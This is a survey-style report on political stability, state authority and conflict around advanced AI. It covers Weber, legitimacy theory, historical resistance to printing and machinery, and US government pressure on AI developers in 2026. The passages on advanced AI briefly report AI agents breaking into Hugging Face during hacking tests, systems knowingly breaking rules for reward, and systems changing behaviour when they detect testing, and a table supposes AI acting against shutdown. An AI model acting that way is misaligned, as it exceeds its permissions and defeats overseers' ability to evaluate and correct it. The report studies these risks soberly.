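# Political stability and state authority under advanced AI development

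## What do political stability and state authority mean when advanced AI is being built?

The politics of advanced AI is a young subject between AI governance, international relations and political theory. It concerns how governments, rival states and groups within a society respond when someone tries to build AI systems that could do most of the mental work people now do. Such systems might make their owners very powerful and leave everyone else with little to bargain with. People who expect this could respond with new laws, revolt or war. Whether they would depends partly on the technology and partly on older questions, such as why people obey a state.

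### State authority

Discussions of state authority usually start with *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919). Weber defined the state by its means rather than its ends. A group of people forms a state if others accept that it alone may use force, or allow its use, on its own territory. Anyone else, such as a security guard, may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber did not think force was the state's normal tool.

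Weber then asked why people obey. Some obey out of tradition, some out of devotion to a leader, and some because they believe that the rules are lawful. A ruler also needs a staff to carry out orders, along with the weapons and other goods that administration requires. The staff work for pay and honour, and Weber thought that the fear of losing these ultimately kept them loyal to the ruler. For AI, this part of the lecture matters more than the famous definition because it explains that rulers can do only what enough other people will agree to do for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a dictator whose AI systems ran the key functions of the state would no longer need those people.

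All of this costs money, which is why political scientists count the ability to raise taxes among a state's core capacities, along with coercion and administration. Taxes fund the police, and the threat of enforcement gets people to pay them. Much of that revenue now comes from wages, so a technology that replaced workers would affect government revenue as well as the labour market.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) draws a distinction that Weber left out, between de facto and normative authority. A state has de facto authority when it keeps order and most people follow its rules because enough of them think it has the right to rule, and normative authority when it actually has that right. The right can mean several things. At its weakest, it means only that the state is justified in issuing and enforcing rules. On a stronger reading, the state's rules create duties.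 For example, when a government sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it that they didn't have before.

In this report, state authority means a government's recognised power to make binding rules within its territory and enforce them, using force as a last resort. A government can have this authority whether or not it deserves to be recognised.

### Political stability

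Stability is harder to define. The World Bank publishes a yearly index of it for more than 200 economies. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that the index tracks perceptions of how secure political power is and how likely someone is to challenge or alter it by violent, coercive or unconstitutional means. It draws on surveys and expert assessments, which ideology and recent events can skew. If advanced AI led citizens to lose their influence slowly and lawfully, with no coup or riots, the stability score might not change, although the World Bank's separate indicator of voice and accountability might.

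Academic definitions of political stability vary. *Stability, Crisis and Breakdown* (Svensson, 1986) reviews definitions based on the absence of violence, long-lived governments, and the absence of structural change. Svensson preferred the definition by the political scientists Keith Dowding and Richard Kimber, in which a regime is stable when it can prevent threats from forcing a change in the features that make it the regime it is. A democracy can therefore change a great deal and remain stable, provided that it accepts the changes voluntarily. It can also be unstable yet survive for a long time because nothing has tested it, a condition Svensson called latent instability.

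He also distinguished instability from collapse. In Germany between 1930 and 1932, parliamentary rule gradually gave way to governments that answered only to the president. The Weimar Republic had lost one of its defining features under pressure but had not yet fallen.

This definition is more useful for AI. A country whose parliament votes to nationalize its AI companies has changed a lot without becoming unstable. Another country might hold elections as before while its army and tax office run on systems that one company controls. That country could be latently unstable even after a long period of calm. No state has yet faced a challenge from advanced AI, so nobody knows which states could withstand one.

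In everyday terms, political stability means that a political order lasts without a coup, revolt, civil conflict or war. War is included because a foreign attack can end a political order just as a coup can.

### Advanced AI and the advantage it might bring

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most cognitive work. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans as the standard. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks, and note that several American developers openly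 say they want to build it.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems already help engineers build the next AI systems, and if each generation sped up work on its successor, progress could keep accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production, which limits how fast an economy can change.

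Forecasts vary accordingly. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put the odds at 50 per cent that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, estimates have since shortened quickly, and many now expect AGI within a decade, while a few writers say it has arrived.

Two events from 2026 illustrate the state of the technology. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, among their evidence that some AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Rendall and colleagues cite its technical documentation as evidence that leading systems can often recognise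 when they are being tested, and add that such systems sometimes change their behaviour when they do. They say superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility.

Governments worry most that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and to keep that position. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could provide one, since a rival's nuclear forces might still be able to retaliate. Keeping the position matters as much as gaining it, because a state that expects to catch up in a few years has less reason to fight today.

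### Who could come into conflict

A developer is a company or public project that builds advanced AI, and its host government is the government whose laws it operates under. Rival states are the host government's competitors, which watch the development from outside. Groups within a society include workers and voters as well as religious, ethnic and political communities.

Whether AI systems belong on the list is debatable. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) includes them as one of four kinds of actor, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. It argues that voters give authority to governments and customers give it to companies, while AI gains authority because people delegate their judgement to it. On that view, an AI system can hold power without wanting anything. Rendall and colleagues go further and argue that AI could pursue goals against human wishes without being conscious. An AI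 system can "fear" shutdown only in the sense that it predicts people will shut it down and acts to prevent it.

| Parties | What each could fear from the other |
|---|---|
| Developer and host government | The developer could fear seizure of its systems or arrest of its executives, and the government a company too strong for the law. |
| Developer and rival state | The developer could fear theft or sabotage, and the rival state that the company's systems will serve its enemy's army. |
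| Developer and groups within a society | The developer could fear strikes and violence against its staff, and the groups the loss of their work and their say. |
| Host government and rival state | Each could fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage first, or will attack to prevent being overtaken. |
| Host government and groups within a society | The government could fear revolt, and the groups a government that no longer needs them. |
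| Rival state and groups within a society | The rival state could fear a public that demands supremacy, and the public foreign manipulation or attack. |
| One group and another | Each could fear that the other will capture the technology and rule permanently. |
| AI system and developer | The developer could fear losing control, and the system could anticipate retraining or shutdown. |
| AI system and host government | The government could fear a system that its laws cannot reach, and the system could anticipate an order to disable it. |
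| AI system and rival state | The rival state could fear an attack that it cannot deter, and the system could anticipate strikes on its hardware. |
| AI system and groups within a society | People could fear for their livelihoods or their lives, and the system could anticipate popular demand for a ban. |

The evidence behind these fears is uneven. The fear of a violent break between a developer and its own government rests mainly on an imagined scenario. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a robotics company that shoots down foreign spy drones and then, without permission, strikes the country that sent them. Its government sends in the police. The executives, afraid for their lives and freedom, launch a covert cyberattack on that government, which traces the attack and sends soldiers. Robotics companies elsewhere become afraid, and fighting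 spreads to other countries. The scenario shows a plausible mechanism, in which each side's attempt to protect itself gives the other a reason to escalate, but it doesn't show how likely any of this is. Actual disputes, such as the one between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon, have stayed far short of violence.

There is better evidence about how rival states view companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman play at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A developer therefore cannot stay out of a contest between states merely by being private.

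*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, compares a future state funded by AI revenue with present states funded by oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that states funded this way have little incentive to look after their citizens. Its claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, but a government that does not depend on its citizens' work still has one less reason to listen to them.

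Each party is also made up of multiple actors. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that control of an automated army could fall to foreign enemies, to people at the companies that build it, or to politicians already in office, who could use it for a coup against their own constitution.

### Danger, fear and legitimacy

Debates about AI and conflict often mix separate questions, one of which is whether advanced AI makes conflict more likely. Rendall and colleagues see ways it could raise or lower the risk. Economic growth could ease scarcity, and AI could help states monitor arms control agreements or avoid the misjudgements that lead to war. It might also ease the commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. But automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. AI strength is also harder to measure than a missile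 stockpile, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. They conclude that the overall effect is very hard to predict. Timing seems to matter, because several of the benefits depend on mature and widely trusted systems, while the uncertainty about who is ahead begins during the race to build them.

Mistaken fear of AI can also cause conflict. Patell and Guest's argument depends on this possibility. They write that even if a decisive advantage is technically out of reach, rivals who see American AI as a severe threat may become more willing to take extreme preventive action. Rendall and colleagues also expect that unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack.

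Officials could just as easily make the opposite error and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would then have no motive to attack a rival over it, but they would also see no need to guard against AI that escapes control. Because governments act on what they believe, better measurement of what AI can do would not settle how they will behave. A rival's fear and a dangerous system also require different remedies, since reassuring the rival does not make the system safer, and a rival who cannot inspect a safe system may still fear it.

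Whether a government's reaction is legitimate is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which concerns what people believe about their rulers, from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether the use of power is justified. A host government might seize a developer's data centres because it thinks the systems inside are a threat. The seizure would be legitimate in the descriptive sense if officials, courts and the public accepted it as rightful.

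Whether the seizure would be legitimate in the normative sense depends on the theory. For Thomas Hobbes, a sovereign rules legitimately as long as he protects his subjects, so a real danger would largely justify the seizure. John Locke required consent and set limits on what any ruler may do. Joseph Raz, a modern legal philosopher, held that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. A government that understood the AI systems less well than the engineers it was overruling would have difficulty meeting that test.

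Whether the danger is real therefore does not determine whether the seizure is right or lawful. A rival state that bombed the same data centres would be in a different position, because it has no authority over the developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority notes that a state's right to govern presupposes that other states have a duty not to interfere. The attacker would need another justification, presumably self-defence.

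### The questions in order

Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of advanced AI, so the first question is how governments and displaced workers have responded to earlier disruptive technologies. The second is how governments are asserting authority over the companies that build advanced AI. The third is whether advanced AI could let a few people, or the systems themselves, take power from citizens. The last is whether a race for advanced AI could lead one state to attack another.

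The remaining questions concern remedies. Can threats of sabotage keep the peace between AI powers? Can a leading state convince its rivals that it will not dominate them? Would sharing ownership and gains remove the motive to fight? Could an international body or treaty govern the technology? Would limits based on law and human rights make AI acceptable to rival groups? Would legal rights for AI systems prevent conflict with humans? The answers bear on the last and most general question of whether anyone can develop advanced AI without provoking conflict.

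## How have governments and displaced workers responded to earlier disruptive technologies?

For much of the nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed railways and factories, even though these would have made their countries richer and given them more to tax. Britain's rulers let both spread. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, attribute the difference to how secure each set of rulers felt.

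### Why rulers block useful technologies

On this account, rulers block a technology when they expect it to make them easier to replace. It can enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners who then wanted a share of power. It can also make unrest harder to predict. A ruler who knows which regions are likely to revolt can station soldiers there, but after an economic upheaval a revolt could start anywhere, so he has to spread the same soldiers more thinly.

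The winners could offer to compensate the ruler, but nobody could hold them to the promise once he had lost power. Because of this commitment problem, Acemoglu and Robinson think that losing power matters more to rulers than losing income. A ruler who was sure of staying in office could tax the winners. Britain's landowners kept their power and supported industry even though it lowered the value of their land.

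The model itself is a short game between a ruler and the citizens:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that would multiply output by α, a number greater than 1. Adoption costs nothing.
2. Chance sets how much it would cost the citizens to replace him. The average cost is μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has blocked it, where γ is at least 1.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him, whichever leaves them better off.
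4. A new ruler always adopts the technology, since he has already won office and wants the extra revenue.

Here μ stands for how entrenched the ruler is, and γ for how much of that advantage the technology would erode. Actual costs fall evenly within half a unit on either side of the average. The citizens remove a ruler who has adopted the technology only if replacing him costs less than nothing, which can happen when he is incompetent. He therefore survives with probability ½ + μ. They remove a ruler who has blocked it whenever the cost is below α − 1, the gain they are missing, so he survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1. A surviving ruler who adopted the technology collects α times as much tax, so he adopts it when

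α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

If the technology raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and γ is 4, three rulers who differ only in how entrenched they are would choose as follows. Payoffs are multiples of what a ruler who is certain to survive earns from the old technology.

| Ruler | Survival and payoff if he adopts | Survival and payoff if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested (μ = 0) | 50%, 0.55 | 40%, 0.40 | Adopts |
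| Half-secure (μ = 0.1) | 60%, 0.66 | 80%, 0.80 | Blocks |
| Secure (μ = 0.5) | 100%, 1.10 | 100%, 1.00 | Adopts |

The contested ruler has no advantage to lose from new technology, and citizens will probably remove him if he blocks it and denies them the benefits. The secure ruler stays in office either way, so he allows the technology and takes the extra tax revenue. Only the partly secure ruler gains from blocking it, because he values a better chance of staying in office more than a 10% increase in tax revenue.

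Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that rulers are more likely to block a new technology when office brings them income that the technology would not increase, such as feudal dues, and less likely when the workforce is well educated, since the technology then yields more. A foreign threat, they argue, usually pushes rulers towards adoption because a backward country is easier to invade.

The history fits reasonably well. Prussia's landed nobility distrusted railways and factories until the 1850s, when it secured its position by allying with parts of the middle class. On a scale where Britain in 1900 scores 100, German industrial output per head rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia's rose from 8 to 20.

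Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. They suggest that defeat in the Crimean War weakened the tsar at home as well as exposing him to enemies abroad. In their model, a ruler who becomes weaker at home might start or stop blocking new technology, depending on how secure he was before. The theory can therefore fit almost any outcome unless someone measures that security independently.

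### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire is a popular test case because its rulers seem to have treated the printing press in two different ways. Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. But nobody had official permission to print Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until the 1720s.

*The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes the Ottoman delay in adopting mass printing to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars. The scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule and tax them, which made taxes cheaper to collect. They passed on knowledge mostly by word of mouth, from teacher to pupil. Printed books would have let people learn without them and so reduced the scholars' influence.

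In the model, the sultan's revenue is the size of the economy multiplied by the share he can collect. If printing enlarged the economy by 10 per cent but cut his share from 20 per cent to 15, his revenue would fall from 20 to 16.5 per cent of the economy's original size, and he would be better off without printing. The same reasoning explains why the Ottomans took up firearms within decades, since guns enlarged the territory they could tax and made their tax collectors harder to resist.

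Coşgel and colleagues argue that European rulers had less to fear from the printing press because by 1450 they relied less on the Church for their legitimacy. Suppression would also have done them more harm, since a printer could move to a neighbouring state. More than 110 presses were at work in western Europe by 1480.

The Ottoman sultan Ahmed III eventually licensed printing in Turkish, giving İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner the exclusive right. A religious ruling excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Qur'an, and named scholars to check the texts. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultan could allow this because provincial notables had become a second source of support, while corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation.

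The evidence for an Ottoman ban on printing is weak. Many histories cite an edict of 1485 that made printing punishable by death, but no one has produced it. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) argues that the ban was a rumour that began in early modern Europe, spread to the Ottomans in the nineteenth century and came to be accepted as fact in the twentieth. Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edict is doubtful, but infer a restriction from the absence of locally printed books in Turkish and from the wording of Müteferrika's permit, which promised that printing would not "again be hidden".

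The scholars' hostility to printing is also uncertain. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, found that religious scholars worked as editors and correctors at presses in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and even ran them. This evidence postdates the legalisation of printing, so it cannot settle what scholars thought in 1500, but it counts against the view that they were inherently opposed to print.

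Low demand may also have mattered. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, yet the licensed industry produced only 33 books in the rest of the century. Output rose sharply after 1831, as six new presses published 278 books in a decade. The licence is therefore much better evidence than the ban for how a government admits a technology on terms that protect its allies.

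### Atomic energy, cryptography and Libra

The United States government had built atomic weapons, and after 1945 it feared that other countries would build them too. Congress responded by creating a state monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime programme from the army and became the only lawful owner of fissile material, though it had to compensate anyone whose material it took. Congress also barred patents on atomic weapons and made nearly all information about making them secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, with the worst disclosures punishable by death.

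American diplomats proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. The United States kept its atomic secrets even from Britain, an ally that had helped to develop the bomb. But the Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the wartime project, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested its own in 1952. The US government loosened its domestic monopoly on atomic energy once companies wanted to generate electricity. From 1954 Congress allowed them to own reactors under licence, but the state kept control of weapons.

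Officials feared that cryptography would stop them from reading other people's messages. Strong encryption had been largely a military tool, but by the early 1990s anyone with a personal computer could use it. American law allowed its use inside the country but classed it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it and could generally sell only weakened versions abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left copies of the keys with government agencies. The Justice Department bought Clipper telephones in the hope of making the chip a standard.

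Few buyers outside the US government wanted phones with the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the part of the system that gave the government access. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his encryption program spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case without charges. Software companies complained that export rules stopped them from selling encryption that foreign competitors were selling, and programmers argued in court that code was speech. The government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000.

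In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a basket of ordinary currencies, with payment companies among its partners. Facebook had more than two billion users, and finance ministers feared that a private currency on that scale would weaken their control over monetary policy and make money laundering easier. France and Germany declared that no private body could claim monetary power, which they regarded as part of national sovereignty.

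Governments stopped Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, without passing a special law. Two American senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that regulators would scrutinize all their business if they took part, and the three companies left in October 2019. Libra's managers gave up their plan to back it with a basket of currencies, renamed it Diem, and applied for a licence first in Switzerland and then, through a partner bank, in the United States. They sold the project's assets in January 2022 after concluding that American regulators would not let it go ahead. In 2025, Congress passed a law that lets licensed firms issue digital dollars, with extra requirements for large companies outside finance.

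In these later cases, officials feared that the state would lose its sole possession of a weapon, its ability to intercept messages, or its control of money, not that a ruler would lose office. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory leaves out this motive, which even a perfectly secure government can have. The outcomes seem to have depended on whether the technology required something that officials could withhold. Making fissile material requires large plants and a currency requires banks, but encryption software only had to be copied.

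### Machine-breaking

Workers have had fewer ways to respond than governments. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Many of these Luddites objected less to the machines themselves than to employers who used them to make shoddy goods or to hire untrained workers at lower wages. Parliament made breaking textile frames a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers into the affected counties. In January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

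In this case, the state used force to support the technology. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of a landed elite secure enough to let industry grow. It also shows that, under such an elite, people displaced by machines could face state force.

Much better evidence exists for the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Farm labourers had depended on threshing, the beating of grain from its husks, for up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines whether the riots broke out where the machines had spread. It combines threshing machine advertisements, found by searching 118,758 newspaper issues, with machines recorded in agricultural surveys, and compares the results with records of more than 3,000 incidents.

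In Caprettini and Voth's study of 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent where they found no machine and 26.1 per cent where they found one. That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type, since early machines were profitable only for wheat and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with no heavy soil, and clearly fewer riots. Before 1830, soil type had made no difference to unrest.

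The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots, but the soil method gives about 6.5. Part of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had advertisements that mentioned one. If the same share of machines went unadvertised everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean roughly 0.7 per actual machine. Soil could also have affected unrest through the poor harvest of 1830. If the harvest hit wheat districts hardest, some of their anger had nothing to do with machines.

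The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other jobs, as it was further away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth regard these results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller samples. Voth told the American Economic Association that the interesting question about the riots, as with a wildfire, is what conditions allowed them to spread.

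The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned escaped execution. The rioters still had some success. According to an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, farmers in the affected areas adopted technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and patenting also slowed.

### Automation and voting

Displaced workers in a democracy can vote instead of rioting. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies how they vote. It estimates which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before automation, rather than using their current job, because robots may already have pushed some people into other work. It combines these estimates with scores for how easily machines could do those jobs and with the pace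 at which the person's country installed robots.

In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right. Anelli and colleagues found that this link held after they accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Because politics might itself affect robot adoption, in an earlier version of the study they predicted adoption from its pace in other countries. They also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

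Robots are not shown to be the main cause of the radical right's rise, and Anelli and his co-authors told PsyPost that they had documented one process among many. It is also not obvious why losing work to a robot would lead to nationalism. Stanig suspected that the decline of trade unions helps to explain why the discontent moved right, and said that the team was collecting data to test this. If he is correct, the political effect of automation depends heavily on which organisations exist to channel discontent.

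Colantone was more hopeful about remedies. He told Bocconi University that firms that install robots tend to be successful, unlike the industries that import competition destroyed, so there is at least money to redistribute. A government might still choose not to redistribute it.

### What people say and do about AI

Most evidence on public reactions to AI is about opinion. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

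The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 per cent did not want anyone to build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or did not want it at all. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. Respondents also risked nothing by answering this way and did not have to say what they would give up for a halt.

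Worry about automation may not change what people want from government. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Baobao Zhang, 2019) reports three survey experiments with American workers. Information about automation convinced them that it threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This suggests that warnings alone will change few votes. The result is consistent with the European voting study, since reading about job losses is different from living through them.

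So far, people's actions against AI have been narrower than their opinions about it. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI, which supports Stanig's point about unions. In September 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Local campaigns against data centres have had more effect on the industry. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these campaigns, counted $64 billion in American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Many of these opponents were worried about water, noise and electricity bills, so their success is weak evidence of support for halting AI. But it shows that people who would never join a movement against AI may still obstruct it when it affects their neighbourhood.

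### How far the comparison with AI holds

Historians remember printing, the atomic bomb and the machines the Luddites broke because people reacted strongly to them. Governments have ignored or welcomed many other inventions, so we cannot use a list of famous confrontations to work out how often a new technology causes one. The threshing machine data are more useful for this because they include parishes that had no riots. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had none.

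The Swing labourers also faced an unusually harsh shock. Caprettini and Voth note that more recent technologies displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, and did so gradually while creating skilled work elsewhere. Advanced AI could break that pattern if it replaced many kinds of workers at once, because they would have no equivalent of the nearby manufacturing town where they could find other work.

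How closely rulers' responses to AI resemble their responses to earlier technologies depends on who controls the AI. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that adopting a technology never makes a ruler harder to replace, even if the extra income gives citizens a reason to keep him. That is plausible for factories, which created new rivals and new crowds, but less so for an AI system that monitors protesters or replaces disloyal officials. Such a system would resemble Ottoman firearms more than the Ottoman press. A government that is only partly secure in power might therefore block an independent company's AI and rush to adopt its own.

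Every measure in these cases also depended on opposition coming only from people, which may not be true with advanced AI. When a sultan licensed a press or Congress took over a uranium plant, officials could question, bribe or arrest their opponents. A press could not copy itself to another city, and a reactor could not anticipate an inspection. If an AI system could do such things, a government that had seized the building and won over the staff might still not control the system.

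## How are governments asserting authority over the companies that build advanced AI?

Most of the leading developers are private American companies, which gives the United States government more direct power over advanced AI than any other government has. In 2026 it asked developers to share new models before release, tried to cut one of them off from all federal business, and barred foreigners from using that company's best models for 18 days, all without taking ownership of the companies.

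### From voluntary promises to public ownership

A government can choose among many instruments. The table lists them roughly from mild to severe.

| Instrument | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | A public promise that it cannot enforce in court | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Testing | Knowledge of what a model can do before its release | The US order of June 2026 inviting developers to share models early |
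| Licensing | The power to refuse permission | US licences for nuclear reactors |
| Procurement terms | A say over a product, backed by the threat to buy elsewhere | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause |
| Export controls | The power to decide which foreigners may use a product | The US restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Compelled production | Goods or services that a company does not want to supply on those terms | The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use in February 2026 |
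| Equity stake | A share of the profits and sometimes a vote | The US government's stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, from 2025 |
| Full nationalisation | Ownership and the right to give orders | Britain's takeover of its coal mines in 1947 |

The legal form of a government measure is a poor guide to its effect. The US government took a stake in the chip maker Intel without getting a seat on its board. A ban on government purchases can cost a company billions of dollars, even though the company stays entirely in private hands.

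Voluntary measures can also be hard to refuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the June order as a framework under which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tests the models, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, two weeks after the government had restricted a competitor's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal.

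### The soft nationalisation thesis

Under soft nationalisation, a government gradually gains more control over AI developers through contracts, rules and security demands, without taking ownership of them. AI governance researchers proposed the idea in 2024 as an alternative to a popular forecast that Washington would gather AI research into a single state programme like the Manhattan Project.

The argument starts from the premise that the US government prioritises military and technological superiority. Advanced AI will affect that superiority, and private American companies will probably build it first, so officials will want more control over those companies as their systems improve. They can add controls gradually, and might begin by monitoring a company's work, then vet its staff and customers, classify some of its research, limit its use of computing power or buy shares in it. At each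 stage they would choose a combination that met their security concerns and that courts, voters and investors would tolerate. Regulation would become harder to distinguish from nationalisation.

The thesis treats full government ownership as a last resort, partly because American policymakers generally believe that competition produces better technology. Some developers also belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other products rely on the same AI, so separating the AI laboratories would be expensive and shareholders would fight it. Most importantly, ownership might add little, because a government could tightly control AI's use in hacking and weapons, and foreign rivals' access to it, while leaving ordinary commercial uses alone.

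Critics reply that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary industry. A government convinced that superintelligence was close might find the money and legal authority, as governments do in wartime. Defenders of the thesis think officials would take several years to become that worried and would try milder measures in the meantime. The two sides disagree mostly about how alarmed governments will become and how fast.

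In 2026 the US government used or threatened several of these instruments, which fits the thesis, but so would almost any action short of a takeover. The more specific prediction, that control will grow step by step, fits events less well. The government imposed its harshest measures suddenly, withdrew one within three weeks, and lost another in court.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked closely with the Pentagon until late 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited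 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that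 it was essential.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws. On 4 March his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to agreeing a contract.

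Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, which holds until a final ruling. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the judges saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the breakdown in talks.

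In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond before punishing it, and gone beyond what the law allowed. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government had retreated from that claim by the time of the judgment. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

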